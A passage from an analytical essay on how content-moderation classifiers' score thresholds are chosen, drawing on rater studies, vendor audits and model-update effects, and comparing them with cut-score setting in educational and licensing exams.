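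In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asks whether a score of 50% for sexual content means "basically pornography or a woman in a short skirt". The score can't answer this because it measures confidence, not how explicit the content is. In a reply, a user asks OpenAI to return the threshold behind each flag so that developers don't have to guess it.

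Microsoft's severity scale has four levels: safe, low, medium and high. Its cloud filters block medium and high severity by default, in both the user's prompt and the model's answer. The default is the same for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, so a horror writer's tool and a helpline for teenagers start with the same settings. Any customer can block from low severity upwards or block only high severity, which is the loosest setting available without Microsoft's approval. Only "managed customers" can apply for approval to turn a filter off, and Microsoft says it is not currently possible to become one.

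| Service | Default | Customer can change | Vendor keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | Flags at OpenAI's own thresholds | Any threshold, using the scores | The categories and their definitions |
| Microsoft's cloud filters | Block medium and high | Block from low, or only high | The severity scale, and approval to switch off |
| Microsoft's filter for Windows apps | Medium | A stricter setting | The upper limit |
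| Coral with Perspective | Reject above 0.8 | Any threshold | Jigsaw's definition and labels |

Customers can't filter content that Microsoft rates "safe", even if their own users find it harmful. The documentation for Windows developers is also unclear about whether content at severity level 3 is blocked. Microsoft writes that it blocks content at level 3 and above, but also that the medium setting returns content from level 0 to level 3.

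Some newer models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, read a written policy along with the content, so the customer can supply the rule as well as the threshold. Hartmann and colleagues see this as an improvement, but they warn that it lets whoever writes the policy prompt define harmful content, and that developers track versions of prompts no more carefully than versions of models. A platform might not be able to say which rule it was applying when it blocked a post.

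### How much depends on who is asked

For *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives*, Kumar and colleagues surveyed 17,280 crowd workers in the United States. Each rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-point scale, and the researchers sought five ratings for each of 107,620 comments. They counted a comment as toxic if its median rating was at least "moderately toxic".

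Only 37% of the comments that Perspective scored between 0.8 and 0.9, just above Coral's default, passed that test, compared with about half of those above 0.9. (The paper gives the second figure as 50%, 51% and 45% in different places.) News comments may differ from 4chan posts, and both shares would have been higher if the researchers had counted "slightly toxic" too. But the result is hard to reconcile with Jigsaw's advice that a score of 0.9 means nine in ten people would consider a comment toxic.

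The answers also depended on who was rating. With other factors held constant, the odds of a toxic rating were 1.64 times as high for participants who identified as LGBTQ+, 1.33 times as high for parents, and 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important. They were 0.78 times as high for people who regularly saw others being targeted, possibly because they had grown used to it. The differences in probability are smaller. If one person has a 30% chance of calling a comment toxic, an otherwise similar person with 1.84 times the odds has a 44% chance. A company that recruits a different mix of raters can therefore change which comments count as toxic without changing the definition or the threshold.

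Mitchell Gordon and colleagues at Stanford built a system that makes this choice of raters explicit. *Who Decides?* (2022), from the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes their method, called jury learning. An operator specifies the make-up of a twelve-person jury. A model uses each annotator's past ratings to predict how that person would judge a new comment. The system then draws 100 juries that fit the specification and shows the operator the spread of their verdicts.

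The researchers asked 18 moderators of forums on sites such as Reddit and Discord to choose juries by gender, race and political viewpoint. The moderators' juries had nearly three times as many non-white members as a jury that mirrored the annotators, and they reached a different verdict in 14% of cases. The test doesn't show which verdicts were better. The jurors are also simulated, so a group can appear on every jury without any of its members having read the comment. Still, an operator who uses the system has to state whose views count, and few classifiers come with that record.

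Even with a fixed panel, someone has to decide how many members must agree. In *Remove, Reduce, Inform*, Atreja, Hemphill and Resnick (2023) collected 54 ratings for each of 368 news articles, 18 each from liberals, conservatives and others. The raters looked for corroborating evidence, judged how misleading and harmful the article was, and said whether platforms should label it, show it to fewer people or remove it.

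On 146 of the articles, between 30% and 70% of raters wanted a warning label. From the same answers, a platform that required 30% support would label all of these articles, and one that required more than 70% would label none. The sample deliberately included many doubtful articles, so such articles would make up a smaller share of ordinary news. Liberals and conservatives wanted action on about the same number of articles, but each group wanted somewhat more action against the other side's sources. A politically lopsided panel would therefore mainly change which articles the platform acted on.

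### Subject experts

Some questions about harm require specialist knowledge. A chemist can judge whether a chatbot's reply would help somebody make a nerve agent, but a representative sample of the public can't. Experts who work from a written rule should also apply it more consistently than members of the public do.

But knowing what effect a post would have doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much harm is worth tolerating to avoid a wrongful removal. Expertise can also be hard to check. In interviews summarised by Iyer, one volunteer moderator said that "there are certain posts that we just know will go bad" and could not explain why. Gordon's earlier work found that up to a third of expert annotators disagree with each other about an average comment.

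Experts may not be needed for some factual judgments. Atreja and colleagues cite an analysis of their own dataset in which the average judgment of 16 or more crowd workers was as good as that of three journalists. But in another study, on climate articles, panels of up to 25 crowd workers agreed with scientists less than three journalists did. How well crowd workers do may depend on how technical the subject is.

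The role of experts is best defended by limiting it to estimating what a post means and what it is likely to cause, and leaving the threshold to somebody with the authority to weigh the errors. Testing bodies already separate the panel's recommendation from the board's decision. Atreja and colleagues also found that ratings of how misleading and harmful an article was could predict which actions a majority of raters wanted. So a platform may be able to have one group judge content and another set the policy on what to do about it.

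### The people most affected

People targeted by abuse know things that other raters miss. Kumar and colleagues read the 100 comments whose toxicity Perspective had most underrated compared with their participants' ratings. Identity attacks on minorities, women and LGBTQ+ people made up 39% of them. These groups also suffer from false positives, because Perspective often flags slurs they have reclaimed.

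It is less clear who can speak for a group. People who share an identity disagree, and a threshold set for a group may suit few of its members. When Kumar and colleagues fitted separate thresholds by race, accuracy was 0.36, slightly below the 0.37 for a single threshold. Separate thresholds by age were the most accurate, at 0.44. The threshold also affects people accused of breaking a rule, and a panel of only potential targets would leave them out.

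*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes work with organisations for people with visual impairments in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya, and little people in the United States. Each community first built a library of 400 photographs showing how it wanted to be portrayed. A designated lead, who had worked to build consensus among members during that stage, then rated AI-generated images from 1 to 5. The researchers trained a separate model on each lead's ratings and used it to filter out images the community would consider poor.

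The models matched the communities' ratings significantly better than standard image metrics did. The communities' criteria also included things an outsider might not have thought of. For example, the Kenyan organisation for people with visual impairments wanted images of blind students in education and careers, to counter the belief that educating them is pointless.

Having one person do all the rating is risky, even after consultation, because the ratings would not show whether a member disagreed with the lead. The researchers checked the consistency of only one lead's ratings. One community's model was unreliable because the community had not supplied all 300 ratings. The study also does not test the method on severe harm, since the ratings are preferences about portrayal and the researchers removed the most offensive images before the leads saw them.

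Hartmann and colleagues recommend that developers define toxicity together with affected communities and document disagreement within and between them instead of averaging it away. This partly addresses the worry about representation, because an outsider could see when a community was divided. But it doesn't justify letting one group set the threshold for everyone's speech. The case for a group's authority is strongest for content about its own members and weakens as the rule extends to general political argument.

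### A representative public

A random sample of the public has a claim to legitimacy that a company's staff and a self-selected group lack. It can also include speakers and targets in proportion to their numbers.

Proportional representation works poorly for small minorities, however. If a group makes up 5% of the population, 54% of randomly drawn twelve-person panels will have no member from it. Larger panels would include some, but a majority could still outvote them on insults it has never had to face. Even if a platform lowered the required share of objections to 30%, a group making up 5% of a panel could not reach it without support from other members.

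Jury learning can avoid this by letting the operator choose a different jury for each subject, such as one with more women for a comment that may be misogynistic. The jury then no longer mirrors the public, and its authority depends on who chose its makeup. A public body or an elected user council could make that choice openly, which would be better than leaving it to an engineer.

Whether raters are informed also matters. Atreja and colleagues made raters pass a quiz on what the platform's actions meant and search for evidence before answering, which most opinion polls don't require. But their raters were American crowd workers balanced by politics, not a representative sample. A platform with users in many countries would also have to decide which public to represent. I think a sample like this is most useful for showing how divided people are. It can show that a platform is treating a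 contested post as an obvious violation, but the required level of agreement needs some other basis.

### Each user

If people disagree so much, platforms could let them choose their own thresholds. Jigsaw built a browser extension called Tune, with a dial that let readers set how much toxicity they saw on sites such as YouTube and Reddit. Hiding a comment for one reader did not remove it for anyone else.

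Kumar and colleagues estimated how much such a dial could help. For each participant, they found the Perspective threshold that best predicted, by F1, which comments that person did not want to see. Average accuracy rose from 0.37 with a shared threshold to 0.68 with individual ones, which they report as an 86% improvement.

The comparison makes personal thresholds look better than they are. The shared threshold did worse than a coin toss because the researchers had chosen it for its F1 score, which can reward flagging far too much. Their figures imply that hiding nothing would have been right for more than 55% of ratings. They also describe no test on new comments, and a threshold fitted to someone's 20 ratings will look better on those ratings than on the next 20.

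A dial can't correct the order in which a classifier ranks comments, either. Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, though every participant who rated it found it not at all toxic. It gave 0.48 to an all-caps comment calling Republicans clowns, which participants rated 0.75. Any threshold low enough to hide the insult also hides the compliment. The best threshold for 21.6% of participants was zero, which hides everything. Either these participants wanted almost every comment hidden, or Perspective's scores did little to predict which ones they minded.

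A better classifier would fix this, but it wouldn't help people who are harmed by what others read. Rieder and Skop argue that a filter on the reader's side leaves harmful content available to those who want it, for example during unrest. If someone's home address is posted along with a call to attack them, hiding the post from their own view does not protect them. And a person asking a chatbot for help with a bomb should not set its threshold.

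Personal choice is easier to defend within a limit that applies to everyone. The platform removes threats and other content that endangers third parties, and users decide how much of the remaining rudeness they want to see. Kumar and colleagues had this kind of content in mind, which doesn't break the platform's rules but still upsets some people. Microsoft's filter for Windows apps has a similar structure, except that the developer chooses the stricter setting for the app's users.

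## Whether a second attempt would give the same threshold

A platform that has settled whose judgments to use can still get a different threshold if it repeats the exercise. A new panel may be stricter than the old one, even if the platform recruits it in the same way. The organisers may switch from the Bookmark method to the contrasting groups method. Engineers may have retrained the classifier, so that the same posts now have different scores. A larger panel reduces only the variation between panels.

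### The standard error of a cut score

The standard error of a cut score estimates how much the average would vary between panels of the same size recruited from the same pool. If the cut scores of *n* panellists have a standard deviation of *s*, the standard error is *s*/√*n*.

The twelve bookmarks that gave the invented platform its threshold of 0.66 have a standard deviation of 0.10. An estimate from twelve people is imprecise, so suppose the organisers cautiously use 0.12 instead. The standard error is 0.12/√12, or 0.035. Multiplying by 2.2, the usual multiplier for a sample this small, gives a 95% range for the threshold of about 0.58 to 0.74.

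At a threshold of 0.66, the platform flags about 2,060 of its 100,000 posts. If posts are spread evenly within each score band, it flags 2,810 at the bottom of the range and 1,500 at the top. About 1,310 posts are therefore flagged at the bottom but not at the top, of which 340 are violations and 970 acceptable. With the bookmarks' actual standard deviation, the range narrows to 0.59 to 0.73, and that number falls to 1,170.

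That range estimates where the average of the whole pool lies. A second panel would have its own sampling error, so the difference between two panels has a standard error of √2 × 0.035, or about 0.05. A threshold of 0.56 or 0.76 from the second panel would not be very surprising. Halving the standard error takes four times as many panellists, or 48 here.

The formula also assumes that panellists judge independently, but most methods have them discuss and revise their judgments. Discussion usually brings their numbers closer together, which lowers the standard error even if a different group would have reached a different number. Comparing the thresholds set by two separate panels is a better check.

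### Two panels and two methods

In *Investigation of two standard setting methods for a licensure examination*, Pitoniak (2002) had two eight-member panels set passing standards using questions from the licensing exam for American accountants. Each panel used one method in the morning and the other in the afternoon.

With the Direct Consensus method, panellists decide how many questions in each group a borderline candidate should get right, then talk until they agree on one cut score for the whole test. Since they all end up with the same number, the final cut scores within a panel have a standard error of zero. But one panel agreed on 34 out of 46 (74%) and the other on 30 out of 45 (67%). The second panel used a different form of the test, which was a little harder. Averaged over the groups of questions, 58% of candidates had answered correctly on that form, compared with 61% on the first.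 This may explain some of the seven-point gap, but probably not all of it. With only two panels, the standard error of their average is half the gap, or 3.6 percentage points.

In the other method, Item Cluster, panellists look at real candidates' patterns of right and wrong answers and rate each pattern on a six-point scale, on which 3 is just below borderline and 4 just above. In the simplest calculation, the cut score comes from the average scores of candidates rated 3 or 4. This gave cut scores of 27.5 and 26.8 correct answers for the two panels, with standard errors of about 0.3 and 0.4. Other ways of turning the ratings into a cut score made little difference.

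Item Cluster was therefore much more consistent, but it set a very different level. The panel that had asked for 34 correct answers in the morning arrived at about 27 in the afternoon. Item Cluster was also less believable, because its cut scores implied pass rates further from those on the real exam, and panellists said they had made little use of the full answer patterns, which were the point of the method.

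A small standard error shows only that panellists agree, and they may all have misunderstood the task in the same way. Adding more people like them would shrink the standard error without correcting the mistake.

*Using the results of multiple standard setting methods to inform policy* (Davis-Becker and Buckendahl, 2011) cites Richard Jaeger's 1989 comparison as part of a body of research that has consistently found that different methods give different cut scores. It adds an example adapted from a school district's mathematics test, for which local educators used three methods to divide students into four levels.

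| | Modified Hofstee | Modified Angoff | Contrasting groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut score for level 2 | 30% | 34% | 48% |
| Cut score for level 3 | 62% | 66% | 63% |
| Cut score for level 4 | 85% | 95% | 77% |
| Students in level 1 | 0% | 2% | 12% |
| Students in level 4 | 30% | 8% | 42% |

The methods nearly agree about level 3, but the contrasting-groups method puts five times as many students in the top level as Angoff does. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl suggest several reasons. Poor results would reflect badly on the educators, who could use their Angoff ratings to keep the level 2 cut score low. The contrasting-groups method pulled the outer cut scores towards the middle of the scale. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl advise policymakers to discount the weakest method, here the Hofstee variant, and to aim for the middle of the remaining range where the other two seem equally credible. Aiming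 for the middle works if the two methods err in opposite directions by about the same amount, which is hard to know. They also warn that the close agreement at level 3 is evidence of reliability, not validity.

On the invented platform, the different methods gave thresholds from 0.66 to 0.90. If the platform reports its threshold as 0.66 with a standard error of 0.035, it leaves out the larger source of uncertainty, which is the choice of method.

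### The same classifier, trained again

Even with a fixed threshold, the verdict on a post can depend on the seed, a number that determines the random choices made in training the classifier. Changing the seed can produce a classifier that is just as accurate overall but makes different mistakes. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) tested how the random seed used in training affects two of the most accurate openly available toxicity classifiers. They retrained the first 40 times and the second 20 times, changing only the seed. They kept the versions whose performance was statistically indistinguishable from the original's, 35 of the first and 18 of the second, and ran them on four collections of statements.

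For 34.2% of the statements, at least two of the 35 versions of the first classifier disagreed, and for the second classifier the share was 23.9%. These shares can rise but not fall as researchers train more versions, because a single disagreement is enough to count a statement. For a platform that retrains its classifier once, the average disagreement between two versions is more relevant. It was 8.4% of statements for the first classifier and 6.9% for the second.

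Gomez and colleagues compare the first classifier to a judge who flips a coin in 34% of cases. This comparison is too harsh, because the versions split by about 86% to 14% on average on the disputed statements, whereas a fair coin would produce a roughly even split. The collections also contain a lot of deliberately difficult material, such as hate that uses no slurs, and the versions would probably disagree less about ordinary posts. But some of the disagreement is hard to excuse, because it occurred even on statements that every human annotator had labelled the same way.

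Conflicting verdicts were also more common for some kinds of statements than others. With the first classifier, about 35% of anti-LGBTQ statements received conflicting verdicts, compared with about 30% of statements attacking women or men. With the second, the rate for racist statements was roughly double that for statements attacking women or men. The gaps were smaller for the classifier whose training data had about the same number of examples for each group, which suggests that more balanced training data might reduce them.

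A panel can't remove this variation by choosing a better threshold, because the versions rank the statements in different orders. Averaging the scores of several versions would make individual verdicts more stable, but the platform would have to run several models on every post.

### The same threshold at another vendor

Classifiers from different companies differ much more. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. One of their tests used 50,000 comments, half of them toxic.

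| Service | Acceptable comments flagged | Toxic comments missed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% |

Some of these differences come from where the threshold is set rather than how well each service ranks comments. On another test set, of mostly implicit hate, Perspective flagged only 1.2% of acceptable statements but missed 75.4% of toxic ones. Yet a randomly chosen toxic statement had an 83% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so the ranking was fairly good and a lower threshold would have caught many more toxic statements. The equivalent figure for Google on the 50,000 comments was only 67%, so moving the threshold would have helped much less.

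The audit also found that all five services relied heavily on words that name a group. They tended to flag acceptable content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, and to miss hate that didn't name its target. In one extreme case, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, though only 200 were toxic. When Hartmann and colleagues swapped the names of groups in otherwise identical sentences, the word "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24 compared with the corresponding majority term. That is about seven times the standard error of the invented platform's threshold. With a threshold of 0.66, a sentence that scored 0.50 with the majority term would pass, but the same sentence about gay people would score about 0.74 and exceed the threshold.

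In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave seven systems identical sentences, built by combining 125 groups with stock phrases. Average scores on the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. By comparing scores with flags, they inferred that Mistral's service flags content scoring above 0.629 and OpenAI's flags content scoring above 0.40. Neither company documents how it chose its threshold.

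The effect of moving a threshold depends on the spread of the scores as well as their average. The middle half of Mistral's scores for hateful sentences covered a range of only 0.014, so a customer could move the threshold a long way without changing many verdicts, whereas the middle half of OpenAI's scores covered 0.747, so a similar move could change many. A platform that switched between the two services and kept its threshold would have no reason to expect similar results. However, these sentences came from templates, and real posts would probably give a different spread.

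### When the vendor updates the model

A vendor can also change what a threshold means without the customer doing anything. This doesn't happen constantly, since Hartmann and colleagues got consistent results when they repeated two of the audit's three experiments about three months later. But the change can be large over longer periods.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* used Perspective in February 2023 to rescore a collection of about 100,000 web sentences. The collection's makers had used Perspective's scores from 2020 or earlier to choose 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale.

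| Perspective score | Sentences originally | Sentences in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

A site that kept a threshold of 0.75 would have gone from flagging a quarter of these sentences to flagging about a twentieth. The collection probably exaggerates the change. Its makers chose sentences by their old scores, so the top quarter included many that the old model had overrated, and almost any retrained model would score those lower. (The 49% fall in toxic prompts that the researchers reported is 46% by their own counts of 21,744 and 11,676.)

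The researchers also rescored texts that nobody had chosen in this way. When they rescored the same outputs from HELM, a public benchmark for comparing language models that had been running for only about six months, the toxicity figures changed for 13 of 37 models, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. A measure of toxicity for a recently published technique also fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, and the researchers found no announcement explaining the drop. Perspective's operators had said that they could not notify users of every update and that scores might change without warning.

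OpenAI tells developers that its upgrades may force them to recalibrate, but a developer may not notice an upgrade. The examples in OpenAI's guide request a model called "omni-moderation-latest", and the sample response gives the same name, so a developer could not tell from a log of such responses which version produced a score. Hartmann and colleagues, in their paper on Perspective's closure, recommend that new projects use classifiers with downloadable weights and clear version numbers. A threshold on such a classifier keeps its meaning as long as the platform keeps the same version, although the posts being scored will still change.

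### Carrying a threshold to a new classifier

Testing bodies have a similar problem whenever they write a new form of an exam. If the new questions are slightly harder, 34 correct answers represent more knowledge than they did before. They use a statistical procedure called equating to find the score on the new form that is equivalent to the old cut score, so they don't need a new panel for every form.

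In one common version, the equivalent score is the one that the same share of an equally able group would reach. If 70% of candidates reached the cut score of 34 on the old form and 70% of an equally able group reached 32 on the new one, the cut score moves to 32. The two groups often differ in ability, so testing bodies can include some of the same questions, called an anchor, on both forms to tell whether a difference in scores comes from the candidates or the questions.

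In the rescored Perspective data, 25% of the sentences originally scored 0.75 or more. After the update, 25.1% scored 0.5 or more, so the equated threshold for the old 0.75 is about 0.5. By the same method, an old threshold of 0.5 becomes roughly 0.25.

Equating two versions of a classifier is in one respect easier than equating two forms of an exam, because a platform can run both versions on exactly the same posts, while a candidate who has sat one form comes to the next with practice. The platform needs either access to both versions at once or saved scores from the old one. It should use a sample of its own posts, since the right conversion for sentences from the web may be wrong for comments on a football site. It also needs a separate conversion for each category. In the Perspective update, for example, the distribution of threat scores moved about twice as far as that of toxicity scores.

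The more serious difficulty is that equating assumes both versions measure the same thing. Testing bodies write new forms to the same specification as the old ones, but vendors often retrain a classifier because they want it to judge some content differently. Suppose an update stops a classifier from scoring comments too high when they contain the word "gay". It now correctly flags fewer comments. If the platform lowers its threshold to restore the old number of flags, it will wrongly flag other comments instead. Even when the totals should match, equating doesn't ensure that the new version flags the same posts.

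A platform can partly avoid this by keeping the posts its panel judged, along with the verdicts. When a new version of the classifier arrives, the platform rescores those posts and finds the score at which a violation is likely enough to justify acting. This keeps the standard of proof constant, while the number of flags can change. The old verdicts remain usable as long as the rule stays the same, but the panel should also judge some recent posts to keep up with changes in content.

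Rescoring a fixed set of posts can also reveal updates that the vendor doesn't announce. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* recommends that benchmarks keep a control set and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control scores have changed, everything else needs rescoring too. A platform could do the same every week with a few hundred posts.

None of this is possible once the old classifier is gone, unless someone has kept its scores. Perspective closes on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw accepted requests for access or higher usage limits only until February. It offers no direct help with migration. A newsroom that rejects comments scoring above 0.8 has until the end of December to score a sample of its own comments with Perspective and save the results. Without those scores, it can still choose a threshold for a replacement, but it can't work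 out which one matches its old 0.8.

Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets to preserve a public baseline. They advise anyone who archives scores to record the query date, the threshold and, where available, the version. Their archive contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, which users have to retrieve from the original datasets, and some posts may no longer be online. They have also asked Jigsaw to release the models for each language and its instructions to annotators. With the models, researchers could keep scoring new text and equating other classifiers to Perspective after the service closes.

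## Whether cut scores are arbitrary and how they are validated

Even if a new panel, a different method and a retrained classifier all produce about the same threshold, it can still be in the wrong place. Testing specialists argued about this most fiercely in the late 1970s, after Gene Glass of the University of Colorado denied that there was a right place to set a cut score.

### Glass's case against cut scores

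Glass (1976), in *Standards and Criteria*, complained about how casually his colleagues chose cut scores. One colleague always required two thirds of the items to be correct because he was a "liberal guy", and another required 90% out of respect for excellence. Neither considered how hard the items would be. On a published reading test, 88% of second-graders picked out the word "girl" from a list of three, but only 56% picked out "firm", although both items tested the same spelling pattern. A cut score of eight out of ten is therefore harder to reach on a test made of items like "firm" than on one made of items like "girl".

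He sorted the available methods into six groups and looked in each for the step where someone has to pick a value without a good reason to prefer it to another.

| Way of setting the cut score | Example | Where the arbitrary choice enters |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's performance | California used the median score of graduating seniors to decide who could leave school early | Which group to use, and which point in it |
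| Counting back from 100% | 85% correct shows mastery, with 15% allowed for lapses | The size of the allowance |
| Borrowing from another decision | Use the scores of people who already hold a licence | Whoever set the licence's standard had the same problem |
| Judging minimal competence | The methods of Nedelsky, Ebel and Angoff | The judges' idea of a minimally competent person |
| Minimising the cost of errors | Weigh wrongful passes against wrongful fails | The weights |
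| Maximising a later outcome | Hold groups of pupils to different levels and compare what they learn | Which outcomes matter, and how much |

Even the last method, which looks the most scientific, depends on a value judgment. James Block taught matrix algebra to 91 eighth-graders and held different groups to different levels of mastery. Pupils learned most when he required 95% correct, but liked algebra most when he required 85%. To get one cut score from these results, somebody has to decide how much pupils' attitudes matter compared with their learning. Glass made the same point about judging how bad each kind of error is. The calculation is correct once the weights are chosen, but it doesn't determine them. The invented platform's assumption that a miss is five times as bad as a false positive is one such weight.

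Glass also pointed out that different methods produce conflicting cut scores. In a 1976 comparison by Andrew and Hecht, eight judges set a cut score for the same 180-item professional exam twice, at 69% with Ebel's method and 46% with Nedelsky's. Glass estimated, on rough assumptions about the spread of scores, that 7% of candidates would pass at the higher cut score and 63% at the lower one.

His deepest objection was that skill is continuous. He compared minimal competence to the "minimal lethal dose", an idea that the toxicologist J. W. Trevan had rejected in 1927. No dose of a poison kills every animal of a species while a slightly smaller dose kills none. Likewise, no typing speed separates people who can work as secretaries from people who can't. Any cutoff above zero has exceptions, and someone again has to choose how many to tolerate.

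Glass concluded that testing bodies should make cut scores less arbitrary or give them up. He thought arbitrary decisions were risky, though not always wrong. In 1975 a Florida school district replaced its definition of "mentally retarded", an IQ below 75, with a rule that combined several indicators, each with its own cut score. Few pupils fell below all of them, so many moved into ordinary classes whose teachers had no training for them. The district soon restored the old rule. Glass would have cut the share of pupils in special classes from 10% to 7% or 8% and watched what happened.

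He wanted to judge change instead of absolute levels, because people can agree that reading has improved without agreeing on what counts as good reading. He admitted that somebody must still decide how large a decline calls for action. His proposal also depends on knowing which direction of change is better. Higher reading scores are an improvement, but a platform that flags fewer posts could have less abuse or a classifier that misses more of it.

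### What his critics answered

James Popham replied that a cut score depends on judgment, but that judgment need not be capricious. Most specialists adopted this reply, according to Shepard's *Standard Setting Issues and Methods* (1980). Cizek groups Block's response with Popham's. American courts draw a similar distinction. A legal commentator whom Kane quotes in *The Bar Examiner* found that judges use "arbitrary" for unreasonable decisions, not for a choice among legitimate options.

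Popham's distinction does let him answer Glass, who described these decisions as "judgmental, capricious, and essentially unexamined". A trained panel that explains its reasoning is not acting on a whim. But a panel can't show which premise to adopt through care alone. One careful panel could require a 50% chance that a post breaks the rule and another a two-thirds chance, without either being capricious.

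Ronald Hambleton argued that contradictions between methods are predictable, because each method defines mastery differently, and so they don't show that any method is invalid. Shepard thought this defence inadequate, because a measurement expert may see that two procedures imply different definitions, but a school board that asks for "minimal competence" can't. She argued that if two numbers have the same label, they should agree or somebody should change the labels. She seems to be right, and a platform can easily follow her advice. Thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9 don't conflict if the platform labels the first "probably breaks the rule" and the second "almost certainly breaks the rule".

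Michael Scriven, Popham and Hambleton argued that flawed standards are better than none. Dorn, in *Cut scores and democracy*, reads Scriven and Popham as defending cut scores by their consequences, though he isn't sure this is entirely fair. He objects that if the pressure on schools is what justifies cut scores, it doesn't matter whether the scores mean anything, and experts end up improving schools by deceiving the public. This is a good objection to using cut scores as a threat. It has less force where somebody will make the decision anyway, because a decent test with a debatable cut score may still be better than an unexamined hunch.

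Shepard accepted that defence only if there was evidence that people would pass or fail examinees even without the test, and if the benefits of the standard outweighed the harm from its errors. She also insisted that better research would never remove the errors near a cut score, because they come from splitting a continuum in two.

She then distinguished three uses of tests. A teacher can set a passing mark informally, because the teacher will notice if a pupil who moved on too soon is struggling and can correct the mistake. A licensing body has to set a cut score, and should check its panel's judgment against the likely failure rate. Anyone judging a whole school programme should not use a cut score. If 10% of pupils fail reading and 35% fail mathematics, the gap could reflect worse mathematics teaching or just a stricter mathematics standard. Pass rates also reflect improvement only near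 the cut.

Glass showed that no method can justify a cut score by itself. His critics didn't refute this, but they showed that some cut scores can be more reasonable than others. They did not settle what evidence would show that a cut score is reasonable.

### The National Assessment's achievement levels

Glass's essay grew partly out of questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the US government's programme for tracking what pupils know. The programme later adopted the kind of standard he had warned against, dividing pupils into Below Basic, Basic, Proficient and Advanced (Hambleton, 1999). Its results describe only groups, such as states and large school districts, so no pupil passes or fails. By Shepard's reasoning, the programme didn't need cut scores.

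The levels date from a period when American politicians were calling for "world-class" standards. Linn (2003), in *Performance Standards*, quotes an official definition of such standards as specifying "how good is good enough", and notes that it leaves open what the performance must be good enough for. On the 1990 mathematics tests, fewer than one pupil in six reached Proficient in each of the three grades tested.

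Two expert reviews, one for the National Academy of Education in 1993 and one for the National Research Council in 1998, called the procedure for setting achievement levels on the National Assessment of Educational Progress "fundamentally flawed". Shepard and Linn helped write the 1993 report. The 1998 panel objected that the judges' task was confusing, that they judged different types of question inconsistently, that the cut scores lacked validity evidence and that the results were unreasonable. Cizek, Kane and William Mehrens had already defended the procedure in the mid-1990s, and Hambleton and colleagues disputed the 1998 panel's account of the evidence in 2000.

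A 2017 National Academies review found that the original procedure had followed the professional practice of its time. But the content of the tests had changed since 1992, and the reviewers called for evidence that the questions, the written descriptions and the cut scores still matched. They also found too little research on how people interpret and use the levels. By law, the levels remain on a trial basis until the head of the federal education statistics agency finds them reasonable, valid and informative to the public. That had not happened when the agency published the 2022 results, three decades after the levels were introduced.

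The levels are still in use. The National Assessment Governing Board, which describes them as what students "should know and be able to do", still listed setting them among its duties in June 2026. Outside scrutiny may have weakened, since EdTrust's *Joint Comment on 2026 National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP)* mentions reports that the panel studying the assessment's validity has lost its contract.

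People also still argue about what "Proficient" means. In *Open Letter to the National Assessment Governing Board*, Lesley accuses others of misusing the results and cites the statistics agency's warning that Proficient does not mean working at grade level. Chester Finn, who chaired the board when it adopted the levels, has called them aspirational. Someone who reads that most pupils are not proficient is unlikely to realize that the label doesn't refer to grade level.

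Defining "proficient" caused more trouble once sanctions depended on it. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required all pupils to be proficient by 2014, with sanctions for schools that fell behind, but let each state define proficiency on its own tests. Colorado counted its "partially proficient" pupils as proficient under the law. Each state's starting target was roughly the share of proficient pupils in a school near the bottom of its rankings. In eighth-grade mathematics, that target was 7% in Arizona and 74.6% in North Carolina. The shares of pupils at Proficient or above on the National Assessment were much closer, at 21% in Arizona and 30% in North Carolina.

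A cut score that does little damage as a goal can be indefensible as a basis for punishment. Similarly, a threshold that researchers chose for measuring abuse can be indefensible when a platform uses it to remove posts.

### Kane's two links

Kane took Glass's argument seriously but considered it too sweeping, because some standards plainly aren't arbitrary. A building in an earthquake zone should withstand the earthquakes that typically occur there. If a job regularly involves lifting 50 pounds, an employer can reasonably ask applicants to lift that much.

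Police and fire departments used to require a minimum height and weight. Courts threw out many of these rules because the departments couldn't connect them to job performance, though a minimum height could be upheld for pilots, who have to see out of the cockpit and reach the controls. Later research on firefighting produced a minimum aerobic capacity of 33.5 millilitres of oxygen per kilogram of body weight per minute. Because aerobic capacity declines with age, a department may still want recruits to exceed this minimum, and the research doesn't determine by how much.

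At the other extreme, Kane placed the mathematics section of a high school graduation test. A future engineer needs trigonometry and perhaps calculus, while many adults get by with arithmetic. The test serves different purposes for different students, so no one level suits them all.

These cases suggest that a cut score has to match its performance standard, and that the standard has to suit the purpose of the decision. An old height rule could have been precise, since anyone can measure height, but its standard did not suit the purpose. Kane adds that for high-stakes decisions, falling short of the standard should create some specific risk.

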